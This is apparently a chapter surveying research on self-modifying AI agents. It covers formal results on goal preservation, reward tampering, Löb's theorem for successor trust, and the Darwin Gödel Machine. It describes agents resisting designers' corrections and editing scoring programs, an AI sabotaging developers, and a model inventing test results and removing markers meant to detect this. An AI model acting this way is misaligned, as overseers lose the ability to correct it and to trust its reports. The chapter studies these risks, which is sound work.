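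The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose that the policy at some step is still optimal, and that it could name a next policy that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives that observation a probability above zero, so naming the bad policy has a lower expected value than naming π₁. An optimal policy would therefore not name it. The next policy must be optimal too, and the same argument applies to the one after that.

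Theorem 16 still allows the agent to rewrite itself, for example by switching to code that makes the same choices faster, as the Gödel machine does when it has proved that a rewrite is worthwhile. Bill Hibbard published an earlier result in 2012, but it showed only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. That result also holds for ignorant agents, which may still choose a different policy and damage themselves. Everitt and colleagues showed that no optimal policy of a realistic agent makes harmful changes.

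### The chess player that can edit its goal

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility function returns the latest reward. But the interface has a bug, and the agent discovers that it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

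We can use invented scores to show how each agent would treat the command. Suppose honest play earns an average of 0.5 per step, careless play earns 0.1, and γ is 0.9. The largest possible value is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a future of honest play has a value of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

The hedonistic agent values the change at 10, because every step afterward will score 1. Since 10 is more than 5, it types the command. From then on it has no reason to play well. It may not care whether anyone switches it off, or it may care only about surviving and stopping people from restoring its old goal. Everitt and colleagues leave open which would happen, but warn that an agent that cares only about survival could be hard to stop.

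The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep playing honestly whatever it types. If it can enter the command along with an honest move, it values its future at 5 with or without the change. In fact, if it made the change, it would get 0.5 for that move and then play carelessly, which is worth 1 from the next step on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

The realistic agent foresees that it would play carelessly after the change. If the step on which it enters the command also scores 0.1, the change is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 by its original goal. Honest play is worth 5, so the agent declines. With one last honest move, the change would be worth 1.4, still less than 5.

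The realistic agent doesn't need a rule against editing its utility function. It can find the bug, understand exactly what the command does and choose not to run it. Omohundro's argument works only if an agent can predict the effects of a change and judges them by its current goal.

### When the designers want to change the goal

The same calculation that protects the agent's goal from the bug can also lead it to reject a correction from its designers. Suppose they meant to build a chess teacher and want to give the agent a new utility function that rewards helping beginners. If a teacher's play would earn 0.2 per step under the old utility function, the realistic agent values the correction at 2. It prefers to keep playing to win, which it values at 5.

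The model does not include designers who could change the agent from outside, but Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist them. Such an agent lacks corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct it, whenever the correction scores badly under its existing goal.

Two useful kinds of learning are at risk for the same reason. Some designers want an agent to revise its utility function as it learns what people value, but a realistic agent would prefer to freeze its current function because later revisions would lead it to pursue a different goal. Agents also need to try unfamiliar actions sometimes in case their picture of the world is wrong. These trials usually lower the expected score, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop making them.

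Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function and assume that this function captures what people want. If it doesn't, the agent described in Theorem 16 will keep the flawed utility function its designers gave it.

### Changing the score and leaving the goal alone

An agent can also gain by changing the program that scores it. The chess agent's utility function returns whatever reward the chess program reports. Suppose the agent can't change its utility function but can edit the chess program to report a reward of 1 after every move. Under the agent's original goal, this future has a value of 10 and honest play has a value of 5, so a realistic agent makes the edit because it still has that goal.

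Everitt and colleagues' theorem shows that a realistic agent won't replace its utility function, but they point out that it doesn't cover an agent that tampers with the information the function receives. Such tampering requires no access to the agent's own code. The chess program is an ordinary file on a computer, and an agent that can run code with write access to that file can change it.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had studied this problem in 2011 with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and alters each observation according to a program that the agent supplies. They considered four agents:

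- A reward-seeking agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at all times.
- A goal-seeking agent scores when its observations meet a certain condition. It programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that does so.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores when it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show something easy to predict.
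- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as it can. It learns little from observations it has written itself, so it doesn't use the box consistently.

Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments, and with proofs where they could give them. For the reward-seeking agent, they also calculated how high the probability P that the box exists must be before the agent will use it. Let r be the average reward the agent expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than P·r + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. With the invented score of 0.5 for honest play, that threshold is two thirds.

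Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the agent's program can only be the original or one that always does the same thing, and the reward-seeking agent gets the full reward for as long as its original program survives. Its best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. This result resembles the hedonistic agent's worst outcome, although here the utility function never changes.

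In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect both their utility function and their means of measuring utility from corruption. The delusion box gives three of the four agents a reason to corrupt that measurement. Omohundro's talk explains the difference with the example of a chess robot that counts its wins in a register, a small store of memory. If the robot's goal is to make this number as large as possible, it can simply increase the number, but if its goal is to win games, a false count is no use to it.

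Designers can try to write the goal in terms of the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes model-based utility functions, which an agent applies to its model of the environment. A chess agent of this kind would use everything it had seen and done, including its own edit to the chess program, to work out whether it had really won. Everitt and colleagues note that utility functions, unlike plain rewards, can also take the agent's actions into account. A designer could, for example, give a score of zero to any history in which the agent edits the chess program.

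Both remedies depend on the designer. A list of forbidden edits helps only if it is complete, and a model-based goal requires the designer to identify "a won game" within a model that the agent has learned for itself. Hibbard expects future systems to learn models too complex for people to understand, and acknowledges that this will make safeguards hard to build in. He proposes that the system learn human values statistically, but this adds the danger that it will manipulate the people whose values it is measuring.

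### Small errors that grow

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent always chooses the best action, which no real system does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but allows the agent to make small mistakes. The agent's first choice, including all its later consequences, is worth at most a small amount ε less than the best possible choice.

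If the agent can modify itself, the policy in force at step t may do worse than the initial policy would have done from that point on. In the worst case, the expected loss can be nearly as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

This follows from discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t reduces the value at step 1 by only γ^(t−1)·δ. The agent's first choice may fall short by ε in total, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The loss can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), because that is the most utility an agent can get from any point onwards.

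With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.01 at step 1, 0.07 at step 20, 1.75 at step 50 and 9.42 at step 66. From step 67 on, it is 10, which means the agent may lose everything.

Tětek and colleagues give an example that comes close to this limit. Each policy in a chain names the next, and the chain takes the right action at every step up to a certain point and a worthless action at every step after that. With the numbers above, the worthless actions can begin at step 67. Discounted to step 1, the loss of all utility from step 67 onwards is 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0096. This is less than 0.01, so the agent still counts as nearly perfect if it accepts a plan that ends in complete failure.

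An agent that can't modify itself, and whose choices are within 0.01 of the best in every situation, will still be within 0.01 at step 67. The comparison requires good choices in every situation because a fixed program could also pass a test of its first choice alone, play well for 66 steps and then collapse. Self-modification matters here because an agent whose policy is near-optimal in every situation can replace it with one that isn't.

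By contrast, the possible loss from an error in the goal doesn't grow over time. Suppose that an agent always chooses the best action according to its utility function, but the function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent may misjudge the value of any plan by up to 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. It might overrate a bad plan by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1, so it can lose at most 0.2. In general, the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the error per step and γ is the discount factor, and it doesn't depend on the time step t. The agent keeps its utility function for the reason Theorem 16 gives, so each later version has the same error as the first.

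The loss from mistaken beliefs also has a limit that stays constant as the agent rewrites itself. If the agent's probabilities for its next observation are off by at most 0.01, the formula of Tětek and colleagues gives a maximum loss of about 1.65 with the same discount factor, much more than 0.2. An agent that discounts the future too heavily can also lose utility by the designers' standard, but this loss doesn't get worse over time either.

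The worst case arrives sooner when the discount factor γ is lower. With ε still at 0.01, total loss becomes possible at step 9 if γ is 0.5, but not until step 918 if γ is 0.99. People who really care that little about the distant future have no reason to object to the collapse. But the collapse is a serious problem if, as Tětek and colleagues think likely, designers use a discount factor only because long-term planning takes too much computation.

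A worst-case limit doesn't predict what a typical agent will do. The example requires the errors to occur in the most damaging pattern, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will perform so badly. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody corrects it. Their model limits the size of an error but doesn't specify how likely errors of different sizes are, so it gives no probability of collapse.

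The limit is also an average over what the agent might observe, so a single run can go wrong much sooner. With the same numbers, an agent could switch to a useless policy after a first observation that has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The loss from the next step onwards would be 9, but it would add only 0.009 to the expected loss at the start.

Omohundro expected agents to think hard before they changed themselves. More thought doesn't necessarily help the agents in this model, because their reasoning about a change may contain the same kind of error as the choice itself. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew how unreliable it was would be more reluctant to self-modify.

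Setting ε to zero gives Theorem 16 again, with one technical difference. Tětek and colleagues say that the equality in the theorem holds with probability 1 but can fail in cases of probability zero.

### Where a language model's goals are

The agents in these theorems have an explicit utility function, but the coding agent does not. Whatever goals it has come partly from tendencies acquired in training, which are stored in its weights, and partly from the instruction and memory files. Of these, it can write only to the memory file in the basic arrangement described earlier.

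The distinction between a policy and a utility function is hard to apply to this agent. Everitt and colleagues note that, in the ordinary model without self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives a score of 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would choose and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent writes "When time is short, skip the tests" in its memory file and then skips them. An observer can describe the same behaviour as a new way of pursuing the old goal of finishing the job, or as a new goal in which tests matter less.

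Tětek and colleagues model self-modification as a special kind of action, separate from actions in the world. They acknowledge that for an agent that is part of its environment, there may be no clear boundary between the two, and perhaps no way to define self-modification at all.

Theorem 16 therefore offers little assurance about a language model. It applies to an agent that predicts how a change will affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its present goal. A language model may write a note to solve its current problem without considering how it will read the note next week. In that respect it is closer to the ignorant agent, which can change itself for the worse by accident.

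The frozen weights do limit the drift. In the worst case of Tětek and colleagues, each policy can replace itself entirely with any other, whereas the same model always reads the coding agent's notes. This is a reason to expect less drift than in the worst case, but nobody can calculate a numerical limit without knowing how the model responds to every possible note.

The problem of the altered score carries over most easily to the coding agent, because it doesn't depend on where the goals are stored. If the agent aims to make the tests pass and can edit the test suite, it can succeed by changing the tests, as some coding agents have done. It can do this without any change to its weights, instructions or memory.

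An agent's goals can also stay the same when it writes instructions for a second copy of the model and starts that copy on a task. But the second agent's goals depend partly on how well the instructions express the first agent's.

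## Is building a successor safer than changing oneself?

A successor is another agent that a system builds or starts, whether or not it replaces its builder. Whether an agent builds a successor or rewrites itself, it must first decide whether to trust a program that will later act without it. Afterwards, a builder that keeps running may be able to test its successor and switch it off, but an agent that overwrites itself leaves no earlier version running to do so.

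### The future self as another agent

Suppose the coding agent has write access to its harness and writes an improved version in a new file. It can run the new version alongside the old one, or overwrite the old file and restart. Either way, the same new program runs, and we face the same question of whether it will behave well.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) treats self-modification as a special case of building another agent, in which an agent builds a similar one in its own place. The paper's agents "tile", meaning that each approves the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, in a repeating pattern like the tiles on a floor.

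Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant take a related view in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which deals with agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent has to predict its future self and can influence it, as with any other part of its environment. It doesn't need a special command to modify itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that it can in principle change its own source code if it can act in versatile enough ways, such as with arms and fingers.

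### Where the proof fails

The trust problem is clearest for an agent that acts only on proof. Let S be a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The builder may take an action a only after proving in S the sentence Safe(a), which states that a does no harm. It wants to start a successor that follows the same rule and reasons in the same system. Its argument would go like this:

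1. The successor takes an action a only if it has found a proof of Safe(a) in S. The builder can confirm this by reading the successor's code.
2. Whenever the successor takes an action a, S therefore proves Safe(a).
3. Whatever S proves is true.
4. Every action the successor takes is therefore safe, and the builder may start it.

The builder has to prove step 3 in S, even though the step seems obvious to anyone who trusts S. Let Prov(A) stand for "S proves A". In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that if S proves Prov(A) → A for some sentence A, then S already proves A.

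Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose S proves Prov(A) → A, and add "A is false" to S as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that S does not prove A. S fails to prove A exactly when "A is false" can be added without contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, which means that S proves A.

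To complete step 3, the builder needs Prov(Safe(a)) → Safe(a) for every action the successor might take. If there are 1,000 possible actions and S can prove 400 of them safe, then by Löb's theorem S proves the implication for only those 400. The builder could ignore the other 600 if it could show that S will never prove them safe. But an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so showing that there is any sentence S can't prove would show that S is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem the builder can't show that.

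*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes the same problem for a machine M with an assistant that only looks for proofs. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, M can infer only that A is provable, even with the premise that the assistant reasons correctly in S. M has to get the proof and check it line by line before it can act. M can't rely on its own reasoning either. It may have a short proof that a proof of A exists, while the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out.

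Weaver finds the same obstacle when a machine evaluates a change to its own source code. Ideally, the machine would first establish that whatever it proves after the change will be true, but it can't establish this even for its current reasoning. Löb's theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer building a successor over self-modification.

### Ways round Löb's theorem

The simplest solution is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Let S be a proof system, and let S⁺ be S with an added rule that whatever S proves is true. A builder that reasons in S⁺ can trust a successor that reasons in S. That successor needs an even weaker system for its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the one before, which makes this approach of little use for self-improvement.

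Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, sets out what else a builder must prove. His agents have a fallback policy, which they follow unless they can prove that another action has a higher expected utility. To start a similar agent, the builder must prove four things:

- The successor departs from its own fallback policy only when it has a proof that another action is at least as good.
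- The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the builder's.
- Whatever the successor's proof system proves is true.
- The builder's action will actually produce this successor.

Löb's theorem means the condition about the proof system can't be met if the two agents use the same system. Soares relaxes the last condition, since a cosmic ray or another agent might interfere with the construction. The builder can then include the chance of failure when it calculates the value of the attempt. Suppose the builder's fallback is worth 5, the successor's is worth 6 and a failed construction is worth 2. With a 10% chance of failure, the attempt is worth at least 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.6, so the builder can go ahead. With a 30% chance, the guaranteed value falls to 4.8, which is less than the builder's fallback.

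Weaver changes the rule for acting instead. The obvious change is to let M act on "A is provable" whenever it may act on A. This handles the assistant and the proof that is too long to write out, but not every case. M might prove that S proves A(n) for each number n separately, yet be unable to prove that A(n) holds for all n.

He therefore adds the notion of an "assertible" sentence, one that a rational agent has a perfect justification for asserting. The enlarged system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and M may act on an assertible sentence as if it had proved the sentence itself. This avoids Löb's theorem because the system has no general rule that assertible sentences are true. If the axioms of S are true, the enlarged system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or that such a sentence is assertible. The drawback is that M must use an unfamiliar logic, in which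 it can't assume that a sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

A successor that acts on its own is harder to justify than an assistant, because the builder has to approve all its future judgements at once. Weaver mentions the option of letting the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, he suggests this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. He doesn't work this out, but the agents in Soares have a structure that would suit it. A "suggester" looks for actions and proofs, and a "verifier" carries out an action only if the proof is valid. The machine could rewrite its suggester freely, since even a badly flawed suggester can't get an unproved action past the verifier. This works only if the suggester has no write access to the verifier and no other way to act. The machine also has to give up useful actions that nobody can prove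 safe.

The mathematics is more unusual when successors can act freely. According to Weaver, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify starting the next and no agent's proving power falls below a set level. Weaver's own solution numbers the agents in order and requires agent i to prove that its action makes the goal assertible κᵢ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that…"). The number κᵢ falls by one from each agent to the next, so every successor has to meet a slightly stricter standard than its builder.

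Ordinary whole numbers can't keep decreasing forever, but the system is still consistent because any single proof uses only finitely many of the κs. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. But an engineer who set it to a million would run out of numbers after about a million generations.

### Trust without proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't have to prove that its successor is always right. It can think this 99% likely and start the successor if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (*Understanding Trust*, 2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle for such agents. They then try to show when such an agent would leave itself unchanged.

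By their definition, an agent trusts another agent, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the opportunity. Trust in this sense always depends on which modifications are available.

One of their examples shows how an agent can fail to trust itself. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try and asks again. The agent knows that it will get $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. Suppose on the first try it assigns probability q to pressing green on the second. Pressing green is then worth 10q dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q), so it presses red if q is below one third. But if it could force its later self to press green, it could press green now and be sure of $10, so it would rather modify its later self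 than leave it alone.

Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such agents gain nothing from self-modification. The result is easiest to prove for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, where the proof only has to assume that the agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. They find this case unsatisfying because an agent that has planned every response in advance makes no later decisions that it would have to trust.

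Demski and colleagues obtain a more realistic result, under stronger assumptions, for an agent that makes one decision at a time without knowing its later choices. Conflicts like the one with the two buttons must not arise, and each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also know how valuable its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. They present their theorems as preliminary sketches.

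*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to misjudge that value by a small amount ε. A self-modification can then look better than it should by at most ε. To remove this mistaken incentive entirely, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all possible self-modifications at once.

Small probabilities of error add up when an agent changes itself many times. In an online exchange about this research, one participant imagined a simulated human brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself. If each of a billion changes had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its values, about a thousand would. To keep the overall risk to 1%, the chance per change would have to be about one in 100 billion. The participant knew of no way except formal proof to be that confident about most changes.

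The other participant objected that human reasoning doesn't seem to run into Löb's theorem, and asked for a concrete example of an AI that would. The first participant could offer only toy models, because nobody knew how to write down a general AI that acts in the real world. Agents built on language models don't need a formal proof before starting a successor, so Löb's theorem won't stop them, but they also go ahead without the assurance a proof would give.

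### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. One part of its program interacts with the world while another searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the reward it is meant to maximise and whatever its designers know about the environment.

The machine searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now will bring more expected reward than keeping its current code and continuing the search. When it finds one, it makes the rewrite immediately. Schmidhuber argues that any rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available, given its axioms, because the alternative of continuing the search already includes the chance of finding a better one.

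Such proofs are feasible for some rewrites. If a new sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one in fewer steps, a mathematician can often prove it. But nobody has axioms from which to prove that adding "Read the whole file before editing it" to the coding agent's instructions would help, because the benefit depends on how billions of weights will process that sentence and what users will ask for in the future.

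The search also takes a lot of computation. With an alphabet of only ten symbols, there are 10⁵⁰ strings of 50 symbols, and interesting proofs are usually far longer. Some beneficial rewrites can't be proved beneficial, because every consistent system of this kind leaves some truths unproved. To replace its proof searcher, the machine may also need to show that the new searcher will itself make only good rewrites, which brings back the problem of trusting a successor. Designers of working systems have therefore replaced proof with tests.

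### What a checker can establish

Rice's theorem, which limited the filter for stored reasoning methods, also limits a separate program that inspects each proposed successor. Such a checker can't be right about every program.

No program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will delete the archive. Suppose someone claims that a program called Check can do this. We can then write a program called Contrary that runs Check on Contrary's own code. If Check returns "safe", Contrary deletes the archive. If Check returns "unsafe", Contrary stops without deleting anything. Check is wrong in both cases, and if it never returns an answer, it has failed to decide.

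But no sensible builder would choose Contrary as a successor. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones. If a program has no command that deletes files and can't start other programs, it is easy to prove that it won't delete the archive. Builders can also use a restricted language, such as one in which every loop runs for a number of rounds fixed in advance, so that every program eventually stops.

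The Linux kernel relies on this approach for BPF programs. Before loading one, it checks that the program will finish and use only the memory it is allowed to. It rejects any program it can't verify, including some harmless ones. Rejecting a harmless successor matters little to its builder, because the builder can rewrite the successor in a form that is easier to check.

The sceptic in the online exchange similarly argued that an AI could limit itself to changes that are easy to reason about, for instance by dividing all possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and checking every transition between them. Software engineers already use such methods to verify complicated programs.

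The other participant replied that this might work for the first successor but not for its distant descendants. The first AI can't examine the millionth, because a far more intelligent AI will have designed it on principles the first doesn't understand. The first AI therefore needs a general argument that every generation builds only safe successors, which requires it to trust the proofs of agents like itself. This difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, so it would remain even if the builder could avoid every program that Rice's theorem makes hard to check.

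The reply assumes an unlimited chain of successors. If a builder starts just one simple successor that can't start others, it may be able to prove what the successor will do without relying on the successor's reasoning.

### Keeping the original

Suppose an error stops the improved harness from reading the model's replies. If the coding agent has started it as a second process, the old harness can run both versions on twenty old bugs, detect that the new one solves none, and shut it down. If the agent has overwritten its old harness, it can't do anything until a person restores the old version from a backup.

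An error that leaves the agent working can be worse than one that breaks it. If the new harness no longer asks for approval before deleting files, the agent may finish its tasks faster and record the change as an improvement. If the old version is still running, it can notice the missing request, as long as its tests cover it. If the agent has overwritten the old version, only the new one can evaluate the change, unless a person or a test outside the agent checks it.

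A backup removes much of this difference. If a program outside the agent's reach keeps the old harness and restores it whenever the new one fails a test, overwriting the harness can be as easy to undo as starting a successor. But keeping the original doesn't help if the successor can edit the original's files or has copied itself to a rented server that the original can't switch off. Either method is safe only if something the new version can't alter is able to check it and stop it.

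Building successors has its own disadvantage because it increases the number of agents. An agent that overwrites itself is still one agent in one container, usually with the same permissions, while a successor may run somewhere else with different permissions. If every agent starts one successor an hour and none stops, a single agent becomes 1,024 after ten hours, and anyone who wants to stop them must find them all.

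### A successor more capable than its builder

Testing a successor is harder when it is more capable than its builder, though for some tasks the builder can check a result that it couldn't have produced. For example, M can verify its assistant's proof line by line. But the coding agent may not be able to judge whether a new design for a large program will still work well after two years of changes.

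The builder can't solve this by predicting everything the successor will do, because the builder would then have to be about as capable as the successor. Demski and colleagues attribute to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff the principle that a theory of trust must allow for this limit and base trust on more general properties of the successor.

Tests provide limited evidence about those properties. An agent that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing twenty independent tests in a row. More tests would reveal this failure rate, but they may not reveal a successor that recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

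The power to stop a successor doesn't depend on intelligence in the same way. An operating system will let the old harness shut down a process it started, however capable the program running in it is. But a more capable successor may be better at finding a security hole or persuading someone to restart it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, imagines a paper-clip-making AI that builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. When the steel collector begins to dismantle its builder's hardware, the builder tries to disable it, and the steel collector destroys the builder.

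The story is invented, but it shows that a builder gains little by staying in place if it can't control what it has built. Smaller steps help, because each version is then nearly as capable as the next and can judge it better. But if each version is tested only by the one before it, small faults can accumulate. Some tests should therefore date from the first version, and no later version should be able to change them.

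### Why an AI might not want a better version of itself

Salib argues that AI systems would avoid improving themselves, contrary to what Omohundro and many other writers on AI risk expect. In his view, an improved AI threatens its original for the same reasons that a highly capable AI threatens people. It may have different goals, and it will be better at pursuing them.

An AI might try to avoid this by giving the new AI the same objective function, the formula that scores an AI during training. But if the formula rewards each AI only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. Even a shared score may not help, because an AI can learn a goal that differs from the one its trainers rewarded.

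Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected them all, including those it didn't need. Similarly, an AI trained to make paper clips might learn to value bending metal, while its successor learns to value casting it. By the first AI's values, the successor would be wasting metal.

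The argument applies to both a successor and a rewritten self. An AI that retrains its own weights may also end up with different goals, so Salib concludes that it should avoid both options. He expects AI systems to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to control the goals of the result. He expects this order because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved the problem of giving an AI the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress will stall for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to the AIs.

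An AI could avoid new training by making exact copies of itself, which would have the same goals. Salib answers that a goal such as "maximise the metal that I bend" makes a copy a rival, and that large groups often behave in ways their members don't intend. He considers faster hardware fairly safe for the AI, although thinking much faster might change its priorities. The AI might also need to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

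Competition could push AIs to improve even if each would prefer to stop. Salib thinks they might cooperate better than people do, because they could show each other their code and there might be only a few of them. He also suggests that they might slow human researchers by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. This could delay a dangerous AI, but an AI that secretly sabotaged its developers' work would hardly be safe.

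Salib's argument depends most on the assumption that an AI judges a proposed change by its present goals, like the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model. He excludes narrow systems that people use to improve AI and that have no awareness of goals, though he calls them a serious danger. A language model may fall in between. It can explain why a new version might have different goals and still write that version because a user asked for it. In 2024, Salib reported that GPT-4 could explain the risk but did not seem very good at machine learning research, a weakness that no longer applies to the strongest models.

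The argument also applies much better to new weights than to a new harness. If the coding agent rewrites its harness, the new version runs on the same model and keeps whatever goals the model acquired in training. An agent pursuing those goals would therefore have much less reason to avoid a new harness than a retrained model.

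## What do today's self-rewriting agents change, and what stays fixed?

Most self-rewriting coding agents change their harness but not their model's weights. An agent runs code to edit its harness files as it would edit any other program, and a new version starts from the edited files.

Ren and colleagues describe several self-rewriting agents. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own program while the program is running, a technique called monkey patching. Live-SWE-Agent writes new tools for itself during a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in 2025, changes its agents between tasks and tests every new version. Several later systems build on it.

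### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. Their system starts with one simple agent, a Python program around a frozen model. The agent has a shell and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. An archive holds this first agent and, later, its descendants. Each round has five steps:

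1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest children go on to 200.
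5. The program adds the child to the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. It discards the others.

Each agent therefore builds a successor and stays in the archive itself, so a bad edit never destroys the version that made it.

To pick a parent, the program gives each agent a weight of

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely to become parents. The weight never falls to zero, so the search can return to an old design when the newer ones stop improving.

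Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects on GitHub, the first agent solved 20.0% of the problems tested and its best descendant solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

These results are from 2025, and the models are older. Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents in both runs and also solved the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini solved the Polyglot tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 for each new agent. The edits left only 51.3% of the new agents still able to edit code.

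Many of the successful edits were ordinary software engineering. The agents added commands to their editor for showing a range of lines and replacing a single piece of text. They also began to try each task several times, keep a record of earlier attempts and have a model choose the best solution.

The Polyglot figures suggest that some of the measured gain was luck or a close fit to particular tasks. The score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Choosing the best of dozens of agents by their scores on 50 tasks tends to favor one that happened to suit those tasks. The method still gave steady results across three Polyglot runs, which ended at 40.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

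A better harness can also help a model that wasn't used to develop it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude, the first agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The harness from the Polyglot run helped other models much less, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 35.6% to 36.8%.

### How much of the gain needed self-modification

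Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. The Polyglot scores here come from the 50 tasks used in the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

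When the first agent does all the editing, it stays the same while it improves other programs, and no improved agent ever works on its own code. Even so, this version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full version, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. The differences of 11 and 10 points are the best available estimate of what the agents gained by becoming better at editing themselves. The estimate is rough because the scores are noisy and this version cost less than half as much to run on SWE-bench as the full one.

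The version that always edits the highest-scoring agent imitates the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison also published in 2025. In their system, too, a single agent solves programming problems and edits its own code while its model stays fixed. The two systems allow much the same changes, but the Self-Improving Coding Agent builds on its best version so far, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine can also build on a weaker one. Zhang and colleagues tested an imitation inside their own system, so their figures show the value of a varied archive but don't measure how good the original was.

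### The agent that removed the markers

In one experiment, an agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims of tool use.

When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result without running anything. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, explains that the false record then became part of the model's input. The model later assumed that its changes had been tested.

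Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds to try to fix this fault, testing each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent earned one point on a task if its record contained no invented tool use. If it earned that point, it got a second if the model used a tool every time the harness called it. The score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

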